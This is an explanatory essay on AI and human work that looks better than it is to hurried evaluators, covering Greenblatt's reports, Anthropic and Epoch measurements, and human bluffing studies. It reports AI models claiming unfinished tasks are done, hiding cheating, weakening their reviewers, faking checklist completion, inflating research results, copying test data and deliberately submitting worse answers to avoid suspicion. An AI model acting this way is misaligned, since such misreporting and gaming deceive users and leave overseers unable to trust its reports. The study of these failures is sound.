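None of these experiments used a hurried person as the grader. In Højmark and colleagues' documents, the grader is a program that scores code. It can process long files without fatigue, and a friendly tone need not affect its scores. Using the quotation marks it rewards doesn't make an answer more convincing to a person, and breaking a promise in order to pass unit tests produces working code. A model that looks for what a grader rewards will produce convincing errors only if it predicts that the grader will reward or miss them.

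Models may also represent automated and human graders differently. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* compares the directions for each in a model's activations. The direction for human graders was associated with words such as "thoughtful", "insightful" and "warmly", and the one for automated graders with code formatting and computing terms. These word lists did not seem to help predict the broader changes in personality that steering produced, so they are only a hint of how a model might act for either grader.

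An episode from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, is closer to the case of a reader who might glance at the work. Højmark and colleagues report that the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model chose its answer to avoid raising the suspicion of a possible inspector, who could notice a perfect score even on a quick look.

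The grader-gap method could test this more systematically, since Højmark and colleagues note that it can also measure other dispositions. In one set of documents, graders would read only the summary of an answer while users recalculated every figure. In the other set, users would read only the summary while graders recalculated. Both copies of the model would then get the same problems, such as calculating the firm's yearly growth. If the copy that expected graders to skim made more mistakes or left out more of its doubts, it would be adapting to a quick read. The published experiments changed what the grader rewards, but did not test how the model behaves when it expects the grader to look less carefully.

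## What deployed models do on work that is hard to check

People now give AI agents projects that take hours and end in a report, code changes or a research paper. Many of these projects are hard to check, meaning neither software nor a brief expert review can determine whether the work is good. The person who set the task often reads only the agent's summary, so a misleading summary can make a failure look like a success.

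In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an account of using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for work that is hard to check. On large tasks, the models often left parts undone but reported that they had finished. They tended to skip the trickier parts, where a reader wouldn't immediately notice that something was missing. The final message usually listed many completed items, sometimes with tick marks, and barely mentioned the gaps or left them out. When Greenblatt asked whether the model had followed all of his instructions, it typically answered straight away that it hadn't.

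He saw the same pattern in smaller jobs. An agent setting up new computers told him only that the job was done, although the script it ran had printed errors. Another built a dataset of questions meant to need several steps of reasoning, but the questions revealed one of the intermediate answers. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment, then identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

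Greenblatt had several agents work separately on raising a score, then told another model to combine their approaches. One agent had raised its score by blatant cheating. The combining model's summary contained enough detail for a close reader to work this out, but it didn't draw attention to the cheating. Greenblatt missed it and wasted time merging and tuning the results.

### A refactoring that changed almost nothing

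In Greenblatt's most detailed example, he wanted to convert a Python program to async, a style of programming in which a task can pause and let others run, so that he could interrupt the program at various points. Opus 4.5 wrote a plan for the conversion and the testing.

The model then wrote async versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

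When Greenblatt asked how the new code worked, the model didn't mention that parts were missing. He had to ask whether it had really implemented the refactoring before it said no. He told it to delete the old functions and use async everywhere. It did part of this and again didn't say that it had left the rest undone.

A reader who skims the summary sees a familiar engineering reason for keeping old code, and may also see that the tests pass. Both statements are true, but the tests would have passed even if the model had done nothing, so they gave no evidence that the conversion worked.

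Greenblatt has some guesses about why the model held back the second time. The tests called the old functions, so deleting them meant changing the tests or letting them fail, and training may have penalised both. The model may also have avoided switching the tests to the new functions because that could have exposed faults in the new code. This second explanation would mean the model was closer to hiding a failure, while the first requires only that it was cautious about tests.

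### AI reviewers

One remedy is to have a second model check the work. Greenblatt found that this gave a reasonable picture in straightforward cases when he told the reviewer not to trust the first model's descriptions. On harder tasks, write-ups sometimes persuaded reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

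Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. When a reviewer objected, the agent often said it lacked time, although Greenblatt had set no deadline, or listed the problem as a limitation instead of fixing it. He eventually required agents to work through a checklist and print a statement that they had done so before they could stop, but they sometimes printed the statement without completing the checklist.

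He estimates that measures tailored to his own projects solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another. Reviewers also seemed to be worse at judging a project if its agents had already been revising it in response to regular reviews. Goodhart's law could explain this even without further training. When an agent revises its work until a reviewer is satisfied, some of the changes may improve only the write-up.

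### Possible causes

Greenblatt attributes much of this behaviour to apparent-success-seeking, which he suspects consists mostly of learned habits and motivated reasoning. He thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. If a model earned more reward for skipping a difficult part than for attempting it and visibly failing, training would reinforce skipping such parts without saying so. In his experience, the apparent quality of models' work is improving faster than its actual quality.

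Limits on context, the amount of text a model can handle at once, may explain part of the problem. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context. Training may have penalised running past the limit, which would teach a model to stop early regardless of who would read the result. Opus 4.6, which has a context of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000, left tasks badly incomplete much less often. But a context limit doesn't explain why the models failed to mention that they had stopped early.

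Ability and motive are also hard to separate. A model that answers a direct question correctly can evidently find the information, but the question may prompt it to check something it had not considered while writing the summary. Greenblatt leaves open how aware the model was of the gaps before he asked. He thinks misalignment is the clearer explanation when a model points out its own cheating only on request, but he is less sure when a model overlooks a flaw in someone else's work.

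Greenblatt is also just one heavy user with unusual habits. He often leaves agents running unattended for long periods on tasks at the limit of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see less of this. He saw cheating well over half the time on some very hard tasks that were easy to cheat on, but he doesn't know how widely that applies. People told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

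In the discussion below the post, another user said that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a working feature and then described the new test failure as an old one, usually without checking. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, wrote that when he used Claude for a paper, it dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because the result looked too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

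Anthropic's staff have also run into this problem. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) summarises five failures that Anthropic published from 886 internal uses of a nearly finished Mythos 5. In one, the model reported that it had verified a rebuilt workflow "end-to-end", but it had never run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user tried it. In another, the model checked only one type of error and reported no rise in errors, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate the model's weaknesses, so they don't show how common such failures are.

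### Disagreement and forecasts

An AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" praised the post but thought it left out the good news. The employee believed that current models don't seek power, undermine their training or strategically hide their mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they never hide them strategically. Another commenter argued that many of the problems are on the border between poor alignment and poor ability, and that companies have commercial reasons to fix them.

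The employee's objection is mostly about how dangerous the behaviour is. Learned habits like those in Greenblatt's explanation can lead a model to produce work that misleads a quick reader, even if the model has no strategy. Users who don't ask about problems in the work also aren't helped by a model that admits them only when asked.

Greenblatt expected rapid improvement. He thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would become much rarer, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear in that time. Both forecasts are for tasks about as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

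### Summaries of failed coding sessions

Anthropic measured one part of this behaviour for its June 2026 system card, using transcripts of programming sessions that had gone wrong. For example, tests had failed, a requested feature was missing, or the model had made a design decision without approval. Researchers placed each transcript in a model's context as its own earlier work, then asked for a status report or a description of the changes. Some requests were neutral, and others began by praising the work. A summary counted as dishonest if it didn't volunteer the failures.

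Earlier Claude models wrote dishonest summaries more than half the time, while the newest ones did so rarely. Anthropic gives the exact rates only in a chart, which Digital Applied reads as follows:

| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

Greenblatt used Opus 4.6 among other models, so its result in a test he had no part in supports his complaint. The rates are too high to represent everyday use because the researchers chose only sessions in which the original model had misled the user. The comparison between models is more informative, and Anthropic believes it carries over to real use. But the test sessions were shorter than those in which Anthropic has seen similar failures, and it thinks such failures are most likely in long sessions.

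In September 2026 Anthropic published a second measure, the share of training episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of exercises, this was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.6's rate of dishonest summaries was almost 90 times as high as its figure here. The second measure covers all episodes, including those in which nothing went wrong, and counts only flat contradictions. Greenblatt had not seen Claude models tell direct and obviously intentional lies. He mostly saw work that looked better than it was because the report omitted or played down the problems.

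Wording can also soften a disclosure. In another of Anthropic's tests, models were given flawed code to analyse data. One script counted two of 42 people as aged zero because their ages were missing, which lowered the average age from 37.0 to 35.2. Opus 4.8 corrected the script and explained the change. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them the script's convention, though it added that they skewed the results and offered to fix them. A careful reader could learn about the problem from either reply, but someone skimming Mythos 5's might notice only that the model had followed a convention.

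These tests suggest that Anthropic has greatly reduced failures that are easy to see in a transcript, such as not mentioning a failing test. Companies can train against failures they can measure. Greenblatt suspects that developers improve most on the measures they have, and that progress on the hardest tasks may be slower.

### Research write-ups

Research is a harder test because it includes judging whether a result means anything. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each could use 3,000 hours of processor time.

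Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch adjusted for slower training and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. Both write-ups still implied that the methods had succeeded.

The models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a method has no effect and chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average run by about 1.5 points. Both models recognised in their transcripts that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol didn't mention them in its own.

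In the write-ups, the models also described their new methods at length without making clear that the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had based them on. Owen and Bye found the write-ups misleading but not directly untrue, which is close to the paltering that Costello and colleagues observed. A reader would have to examine the training runs to notice the problem, and Epoch's researchers had to check every result.

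The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the paper's method. It searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO", but didn't credit earlier work in its write-up. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main contribution, although that change added little to its score.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' complete papers as they would conference submissions.

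They rejected both, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented negative results as substantive findings although the experiments were too weak to support them. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers were less easily misled here than in some of Greenblatt's projects. Over dozens of rounds of revision, they never recommended accepting a paper, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in the same direction. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, nearly all the same failures occurred.

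These papers do not fit the idea of polished but empty work well. The experts found the writing dense and gave it 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but an agent skilled at impressing readers should have done better. Poor judgement about what counts as a publishable result explains much of the outcome, even if the agent had no tendency to please readers.

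Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of dishonest summaries in Anthropic's test, and Fable 5 was close behind, but both still overstated what their research had achieved. A model can simply report a failing test, but to describe weak research honestly it must also recognise the weakness and give it enough prominence. Fable 5 recognised the weakness in its own scoring method but gave it little space. These results roughly match Greenblatt's prediction of quick progress on visible failures and slower progress on less visible ones.

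### How often models guess

Factual questions allow a simpler comparison, because a model that doesn't know the answer can say so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for two Google models.

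If a model answers a share p of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate h, then

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − p)h

share of given answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p)h)

The last two columns of the table assume, for illustration, that every model gets 60% of the questions right.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Questions answered wrongly | Given answers that are correct |
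|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2% | 97% |

At equal accuracy, someone who trusted every answer would be wrong roughly fifteen times as often with the first model as with the last. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues showed that such trust is common.

All four are recent models from leading companies, so a high rate is evidently avoidable. The measure also leaves out the questions a model gets right, so differences in knowledge probably don't explain most of the spread. More likely, developers differ in how they reward a model for admitting it doesn't know, given the pressure to guess that Kalai and colleagues trace to exam-style scoring. The companies haven't published enough about their training to confirm this.

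A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% but be useless, and a cautious model may decline some questions it would have answered correctly. The firm also ran the models at different effort settings, which may account for some of the difference.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was more inclined than its predecessors to attempt an answer, and it gave more correct answers to factual questions. But when a prompt referred to something that wasn't there, such as a missing attachment, it avoided inventing details only 82% of the time, compared with 94% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions even less often, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. According to Anthropic, its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. The extra guessing therefore brought no measurable benefit on that test, and it left readers with more wrong answers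 to catch.

### When a computer checks the proof

The difference between judging prose and checking every step is clearest in mathematics. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shortly after the contest and had experts grade the written proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Nearly all the models scored below 5%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 25%. The models routinely presented their flawed proofs as complete solutions.

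By late 2026, AI was proving some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Nobody could read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks.

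A proof checker can also guide the search for a proof, because it rejects each faulty step however polished it looks. A person judging an olympiad proof in prose has to find the faulty step unaided, and may miss it when hurried.

The checker can't account for all of the improvement, since models also became far more capable between early 2025 and late 2026. People can also do the checking. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder covered the result in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). They had the expertise to test the argument itself, which most readers of an AI's research report lack.

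Even a perfect checker can't verify everything a reader needs to know. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it relies on. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the accompanying account credits contributors fairly. The write-ups in Epoch's experiment also failed to credit earlier work properly, and their results were unreliable as well.

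Most work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A computer can check a program against a formal specification if somebody has written one, but there is no formal specification for whether a market report leaves out the most important competitor or whether an experiment was worth running.

### Measuring the gap between apparent and real success

For tasks like these, one proposal is to score the same piece of work twice. The first scorer looks only at what a user would normally look at, such as the share of tests passed, and a model can game it. The second examines how the model achieved the result, or tests the work on new cases. The difference between the scores,

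apparent success − real success,

measures how much better the work looks than it is. Tracking this difference from one model to the next would show whether more capable models need to cheat less or get better at it.

A developer tried a small version with a spam filter, which was a language model prompted with a few example messages. It classified about 75% of its test messages correctly. The developer asked four models for about ten new and varied examples to add to the prompt. Copying messages from the test would raise the filter's score without making it better at catching other spam.

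In 20 attempts each, Qwen3-coder copied test messages 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11 times, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Gemini disclosed the copying in two cases and Qwen3-coder in none. After a complaint, Qwen3-coder copied test messages again in four of its 15 cases, once saying it had supplied ten new ones. The experiment was small and did not measure the gap itself, which would have required running each improved filter on messages the models had never seen.

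The developer sent every model the same complaint, and even the two that had copied nothing did not dispute it. Sonnet 5's agreement was partly fair, because it had kept close to the wording of some test messages, but GPT-5 supplied replacements without objecting. A model may therefore accept blame because the user seems to expect it. When a model admits a failure as soon as someone asks, as Greenblatt's models often did, researchers still have to confirm that the failure was real.

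Expert grading works for a wider range of tasks, but it is expensive. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch gave models its employees' regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it sets for people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round all six models fell short of the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

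A model can score well on benchmarks and fall short of an employee's standard without its work looking better than it is. To measure what a quick read would miss, Epoch could have graders score each piece of work after two minutes and again after a full check.

Some work becomes easier to judge with time. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that a strategy memo may be impossible to evaluate today but much easier in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. Companies already get some of this delayed feedback from users' follow-up questions and complaints, and a chatbot could ask for more by suggesting a date to review how its advice worked out. Delayed feedback would still miss errors whose consequences nobody traces back to the model, such as a wrong average in a report that people keep using.

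## How people write for hurried evaluators

Students, job applicants and researchers also write for hurried readers whose verdicts matter to them. If they pad, bluff and flatter much as language models do, the behaviour probably comes from the situation and not from anything peculiar to machines. Models also learn to write from human text, so a model could pick up bluffing by imitating students before any grader has rewarded it. This makes evidence about the effect of graders' rewards harder to interpret.

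### A good mark for an unread book

William Perry's 1963 essay *Examsmanship and the Liberal Arts* describes a Harvard mathematics student whom Perry calls Metzger. In the 1940s, while waiting for a theatre rehearsal, Metzger followed a friend into a test for a social science course he wasn't taking, wrote "George Smith" on the answer book and began the test.

The essay question offered a choice of two books, neither of which Metzger had read. He chose Geoffrey Gorer's *The American People* because the title gave him some idea of the contents. He guessed from the name Geoffrey that Gorer came from an English-speaking country, and assumed Gorer was an anthropologist. He then wrote about how hard it is to observe a culture close to one's own. The question quoted a favourable and an unfavourable comment on the book, and Metzger sided with the favourable one to be safe, "but I did not forget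 to be balanced".

The grader gave the essay an A−, called it excellent work and asked whether Metzger could have made his observations more specific. Metzger's friend, who had taken the course and knew the book, got a C+. Metzger's bluff worked only on the essay, which had no answer key. On the test's factual questions he got a D, which Perry attributes to chance.

Perry calls this kind of writing "bull", meaning discussion of the context of facts one doesn't have. The opposite is "cow", a list of facts with no sense of why they matter. By his account, instructors usually give cow a C because the student has worked hard. They fail bull when they detect it, but when they don't, they grade it highly and often don't look too closely. After an evening of reading cow, a grader is relieved to find an essay that shows a grasp of the field's problems, and is inclined to trust it.

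Perry also defends the grade. Metzger's remarks about observers were sensible, and Perry thinks understanding how a field orders its knowledge is worth more than memorised detail. The A− was a fair judgement of Metzger's reasoning, but it was no evidence that he had read Gorer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a long report usually needs assurance that the chatbot has read it. The chatbot in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which saw only about a tenth of each passage, was in much the same position as Metzger.

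Metzger kept to general statements, and a grader who knew the book could easily have caught an invented detail. Wen and colleagues' trained chatbot made up statistics, and the models that Kalai and colleagues tested gave exact but false answers. The scoring may explain this contrast better than a difference between people and models does. Exam-style scoring rewards specific guesses, but they are risky in an essay marked by someone who knows the subject.

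The story is a single case, famous because it was so extreme, and Perry reconstructed the essay from memory. It shows that this kind of bluff can succeed, but not how often it does.

### Length as a substitute for quality

In March 2005 the SAT, an American university entrance exam, gained a 25-minute essay. Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspected that longer essays got higher scores regardless of their content. Winerip (2005), in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, reports that Perelman checked every graded sample the College Board, which runs the exam, had made public. Fifteen were in a booklet for schools, 23 were on a website and 16 had been used to train graders.

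PrepScholar's *How Does SAT Essay Length Affect Your Score?* puts the correlation between length and score in these 54 essays at nearly 90%. If so, length accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in scores (0.9² = 0.81). Perelman said in an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2005) that he could score essays before reading them. Winerip tested this by holding up an essay too far away to read, and Perelman correctly guessed a 4 from its bulk and shape.

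The graders were told to read each essay once and spend two to three minutes on it. But the correlation between length and score doesn't prove that they rewarded length itself, because a student with more to say in 25 minutes will also write more. The College Board had also picked these essays to illustrate the scores, so they were probably more clear-cut than ordinary ones, and the correlation across all essays may have been weaker.

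In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) separated length from content by lengthening reviews without improving them. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, and padded them by hand. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the submitted paper's abstract, turned the form's headings into introductory sentences and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in words. The average review grew from 268 words to 755.

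The researchers then randomly assigned 458 people, all reviewers or senior reviewers at the conference, to rate either the short or the long version of one review. The short versions averaged 3.73 on a seven-point scale and the long ones 4.29. If one person rated the long version of a review and another the short version, the long one had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, with ties split evenly.

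The padding also raised ratings on all four of the specific criteria, most of all on whether the review covered everything it should (0.83 points on a five-point scale). A review with text in every box looks complete, so that mistake is understandable. Ratings of how well the review supported its judgements also rose, by 0.31 points, although the padding contained no new evidence. The raters were experts who write such reviews themselves, and they showed the same preference for length that researchers have found in reward models.

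Goldberg and colleagues also found that reviewers have an incentive to please authors. They compared authors' ratings of favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same paper, matching reviews of similar length that other people had rated about equally good. Authors rated the favourable reviews 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale, two and a half times the effect of the padding, even though they had nothing to gain from these ratings. A reviewer who wanted high marks from authors would do better to recommend acceptance than to write more, much as a chatbot trained on users' clicks can score higher by agreeing with users.

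The trial didn't limit or vary reading time, so it can't show how much of the effect came from haste. It also shows what evaluators reward, but not how often reviewers exploit it. Researchers have since used padded reviews to test software too. *WarrantScore* (2026) describes lengthened versions of 1,000 reviews, made to check whether automatic measures of review quality score them similarly to the originals.

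### Equations, jargon and a fake expert

Some additions impress readers because they look difficult. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge research from the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence with an equation that made no sense in context to one of the abstracts, and that abstract tended to get the higher rating.

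The equation did not make people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine think better of the research, presumably because they could see at a glance that it was irrelevant. A reader's expertise can therefore matter as much as the time they spend, because it lets them make some checks almost instantly.

In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly reported a more elaborate hoax. They hired a distinguished-looking actor, gave him an impressive biography as "Dr Fox" and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, describes the talk as a mixture of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant humour. The actor gave it three times to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators, speaking for an hour and taking questions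 for 30 minutes. They found it clear and stimulating, and nobody realised that it was nonsense. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, reports that nine people said they had read his publications.

The audience in the 1973 Dr Fox study wasn't hurried. They listened for an hour and a half and still rated the speaker favourably. But the study had no control group, and its questionnaire asked mainly for yes-or-no answers about the speaker. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students. They reversed the questions, warned students about the tendency to agree with any statement, and left out the claim that the speaker was a world authority. The students still rated Dr Fox favourably, but when Peer and Babad added a question about whether they had learned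 anything, almost all of them said no.

People usually approve of a lecture because they think they learned from it, but this audience approved without thinking so. Users who forgive a friendly chatbot's mistakes may be doing the same. A rating form can distinguish an entertained audience from a deceived one only if it also includes questions about what people learned.

*The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) quotes results from a 1976 follow-up in which Williams and Ware varied both the content of a lecture and the liveliness of its delivery. When the delivery was flat, students were less satisfied with the lecture that had little content. When it was lively, their ratings did not reflect how much the lecture covered or how much they had learned. In the approval model, the lively delivery closed the gap between *a* and *b*. This is worse than raising both by the same amount, because it removes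 the reward for substance.

Armstrong looked for the Dr Fox effect in writing. Among ten management journals, harder-to-read journals tended to have more prestige (a correlation of about 0.7), but prestigious journals may deal with harder subjects. So he rewrote the conclusions of four articles to make them easier or harder to read without changing the content, and asked 32 management academics to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

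The easy versions averaged about 3.3 and the originals about 4.1. Armstrong took this as modest support for the view that obscure writing impresses people. However, he had made harder versions of only two passages, and both scored slightly below the originals (3.6 against 3.9, and 4.1 against 4.3). Readers seem to have marked down prose that was too simple for a journal and given no extra credit for added difficulty. With four passages and 32 raters, even that is uncertain.

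Padding can also backfire. In experiments published in 2006, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found that needlessly long words made writers seem less intelligent. His result is compatible with Goldberg and colleagues' trial if readers favour text that looks thorough but dislike being slowed down. A needlessly long word slows them mid-sentence, whereas they can skip a repeated summary and still notice that the review fills the page. This explanation is a guess, since none of these studies compared the two kinds of padding directly, but it fits the style of current chatbots, which tend to give long answers that are easy to skim.

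### ChatGPT against human programmers

These studies concern human writing, or text that researchers altered by hand. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) is an early direct comparison with AI, based on questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers put 517 of these questions to the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, and examined the answers sentence by sentence. They found errors in 52% of the answers and unnecessary text in 77%. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the human answers.

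The error rate is out of date because models have become far better at programming since 2023, but the findings on readers' reactions may be less so. Twelve programmers, mostly students, each had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They could run the code and search the web, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They got through five questions on average, spending about four minutes on each pair of answers.

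The twelve participants in Kabir and colleagues' study preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct, concise and useful. Still, they failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers as incorrect. When asked why, seven mentioned ChatGPT's thorough, readable solutions and logical-sounding explanations. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, although the study found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing the errors.

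In the study, 77% of the ChatGPT answers that people preferred were wrong, but five of the eight ChatGPT answers contained errors, so someone choosing at random would also have picked mostly wrong ones. The 77% is also based on only about 20 choices.

The comparison also favoured the human answers. The people asking the questions had accepted these answers, often from among several, while ChatGPT had one attempt. Kabir and colleagues used the accepted answers as part of their standard of correctness and didn't measure how often human answers in general are wrong, so their study can't show that people bluff less than models do.

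Kabir and colleagues compared 2,000 pairs of answers and found that ChatGPT's were more formal and positive, and used more language associated with confidence. The human answers had more slang, more negative emotion and more warnings about a solution's side effects. The researchers also noticed ChatGPT using phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", whereas people wrote "I guess". The programmers identified the AI's answer 81% of the time, so they often missed errors even when they could tell where the answer came from.

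### When polish costs nothing

Readers had some reason to trust polished writing when it took a lot of work. A person who writes clearly about a subject has usually spent time on it, and a careless author is less likely to make that effort. In a January 2026 blog post, *The cost of AI Over-Gloss*, Gureckis recalls that authors once had to retype a page to change a sentence and draw scatter plots by hand, so they included only what mattered.

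Some invented figures show what happens when polishing becomes easy. Suppose half of all papers are sound, and authors polish 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the others. A hurried reviewer who accepts only the polished papers, and all of them, has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3. This rule is crude but useful, since 73% of the accepted papers are sound (0.40 out of 0.55). Now suppose AI lets authors polish 95% of both kinds. The reviewer accepts 95% of everything, and only half of the accepted papers are sound. The gap between *a* and *b* has fallen from 0.5 to zero, although the reviewer is as careful as before.

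Making prose easier to polish also has a benefit. In the example, the reviewer used to reject a fifth of the sound papers for being badly written, and now rejects a twentieth. This helps readers as well as researchers with good results and poor English.

Gureckis worries about honest, human-written papers that AI has polished past the normal standard, with too many figures and a 60-page appendix. He finds them admirable in some ways but hard to understand, because AI makes text easier to produce while reading it takes as much effort as ever. His post gives one researcher's impression, without measurements. If he is right, extra rigour can make careful readers hurry by giving them more to read.

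Bluffing takes a model little effort, which also changes what a successful bluff reveals. Metzger's essay was evidence of a quick mind and some acquaintance with anthropology, which is partly why Perry defended the A−. A model can write a competent paragraph about an observer's cultural bias for almost any book, so the paragraph is little evidence that the model has used the book in question.

### Knowing the evaluator and answering for the work

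People routinely adapt to their evaluators. Perry describes how pupils who notice that their English teachers disagree begin to work out each teacher's prejudices. Perelman examined a booklet of graded SAT essays meant for schools preparing students for the test, and he feared that the test was teaching them terrible writing habits. A student who concludes from such samples that longer essays are better has learned from a reward signal, much as a chatbot does when it is trained on annotators' choices.

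A student who changed quotation marks to suit a grader would seem sensible, so the models that Højmark and colleagues tested did nothing unusual in doing the same. But a student gets perhaps a few hundred essays marked in a lifetime, whereas RLHF scores a model's answers to tens of thousands of prompts, so training can find small weaknesses in a grader that no student would have time to discover. Students do have the advantage of often knowing the person who will mark their essay, which a model in training usually lacks.

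People also have a reason to care about errors that the first reader misses, because they may face the consequences later. If an employee's confident report turns out to be wrong, their manager will read the next one more carefully, and a researcher who invents data can lose their career. A chatbot generally faces no such consequences in later conversations. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but the people who train the model will rarely learn of an unnoticed mistake in one user's spreadsheet.

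Accountability restrains people less than one might hope, at least when nobody checks their work. Metzger wrote under another name and received only an admonishment. Kurtz reports that Peer and Babad cite research, led by Mikhail Simkin, which found that scientists hadn't read 80% of the works they cited and had copied the references from other papers. Simkin wrote to 70 people who had cited the Dr Fox article. Of the 48 who replied, only five had watched the film of the lecture. Babad had also cited the study without seeing the film, though he had read the article several times, and he changed his mind about the study when he finally watched it.

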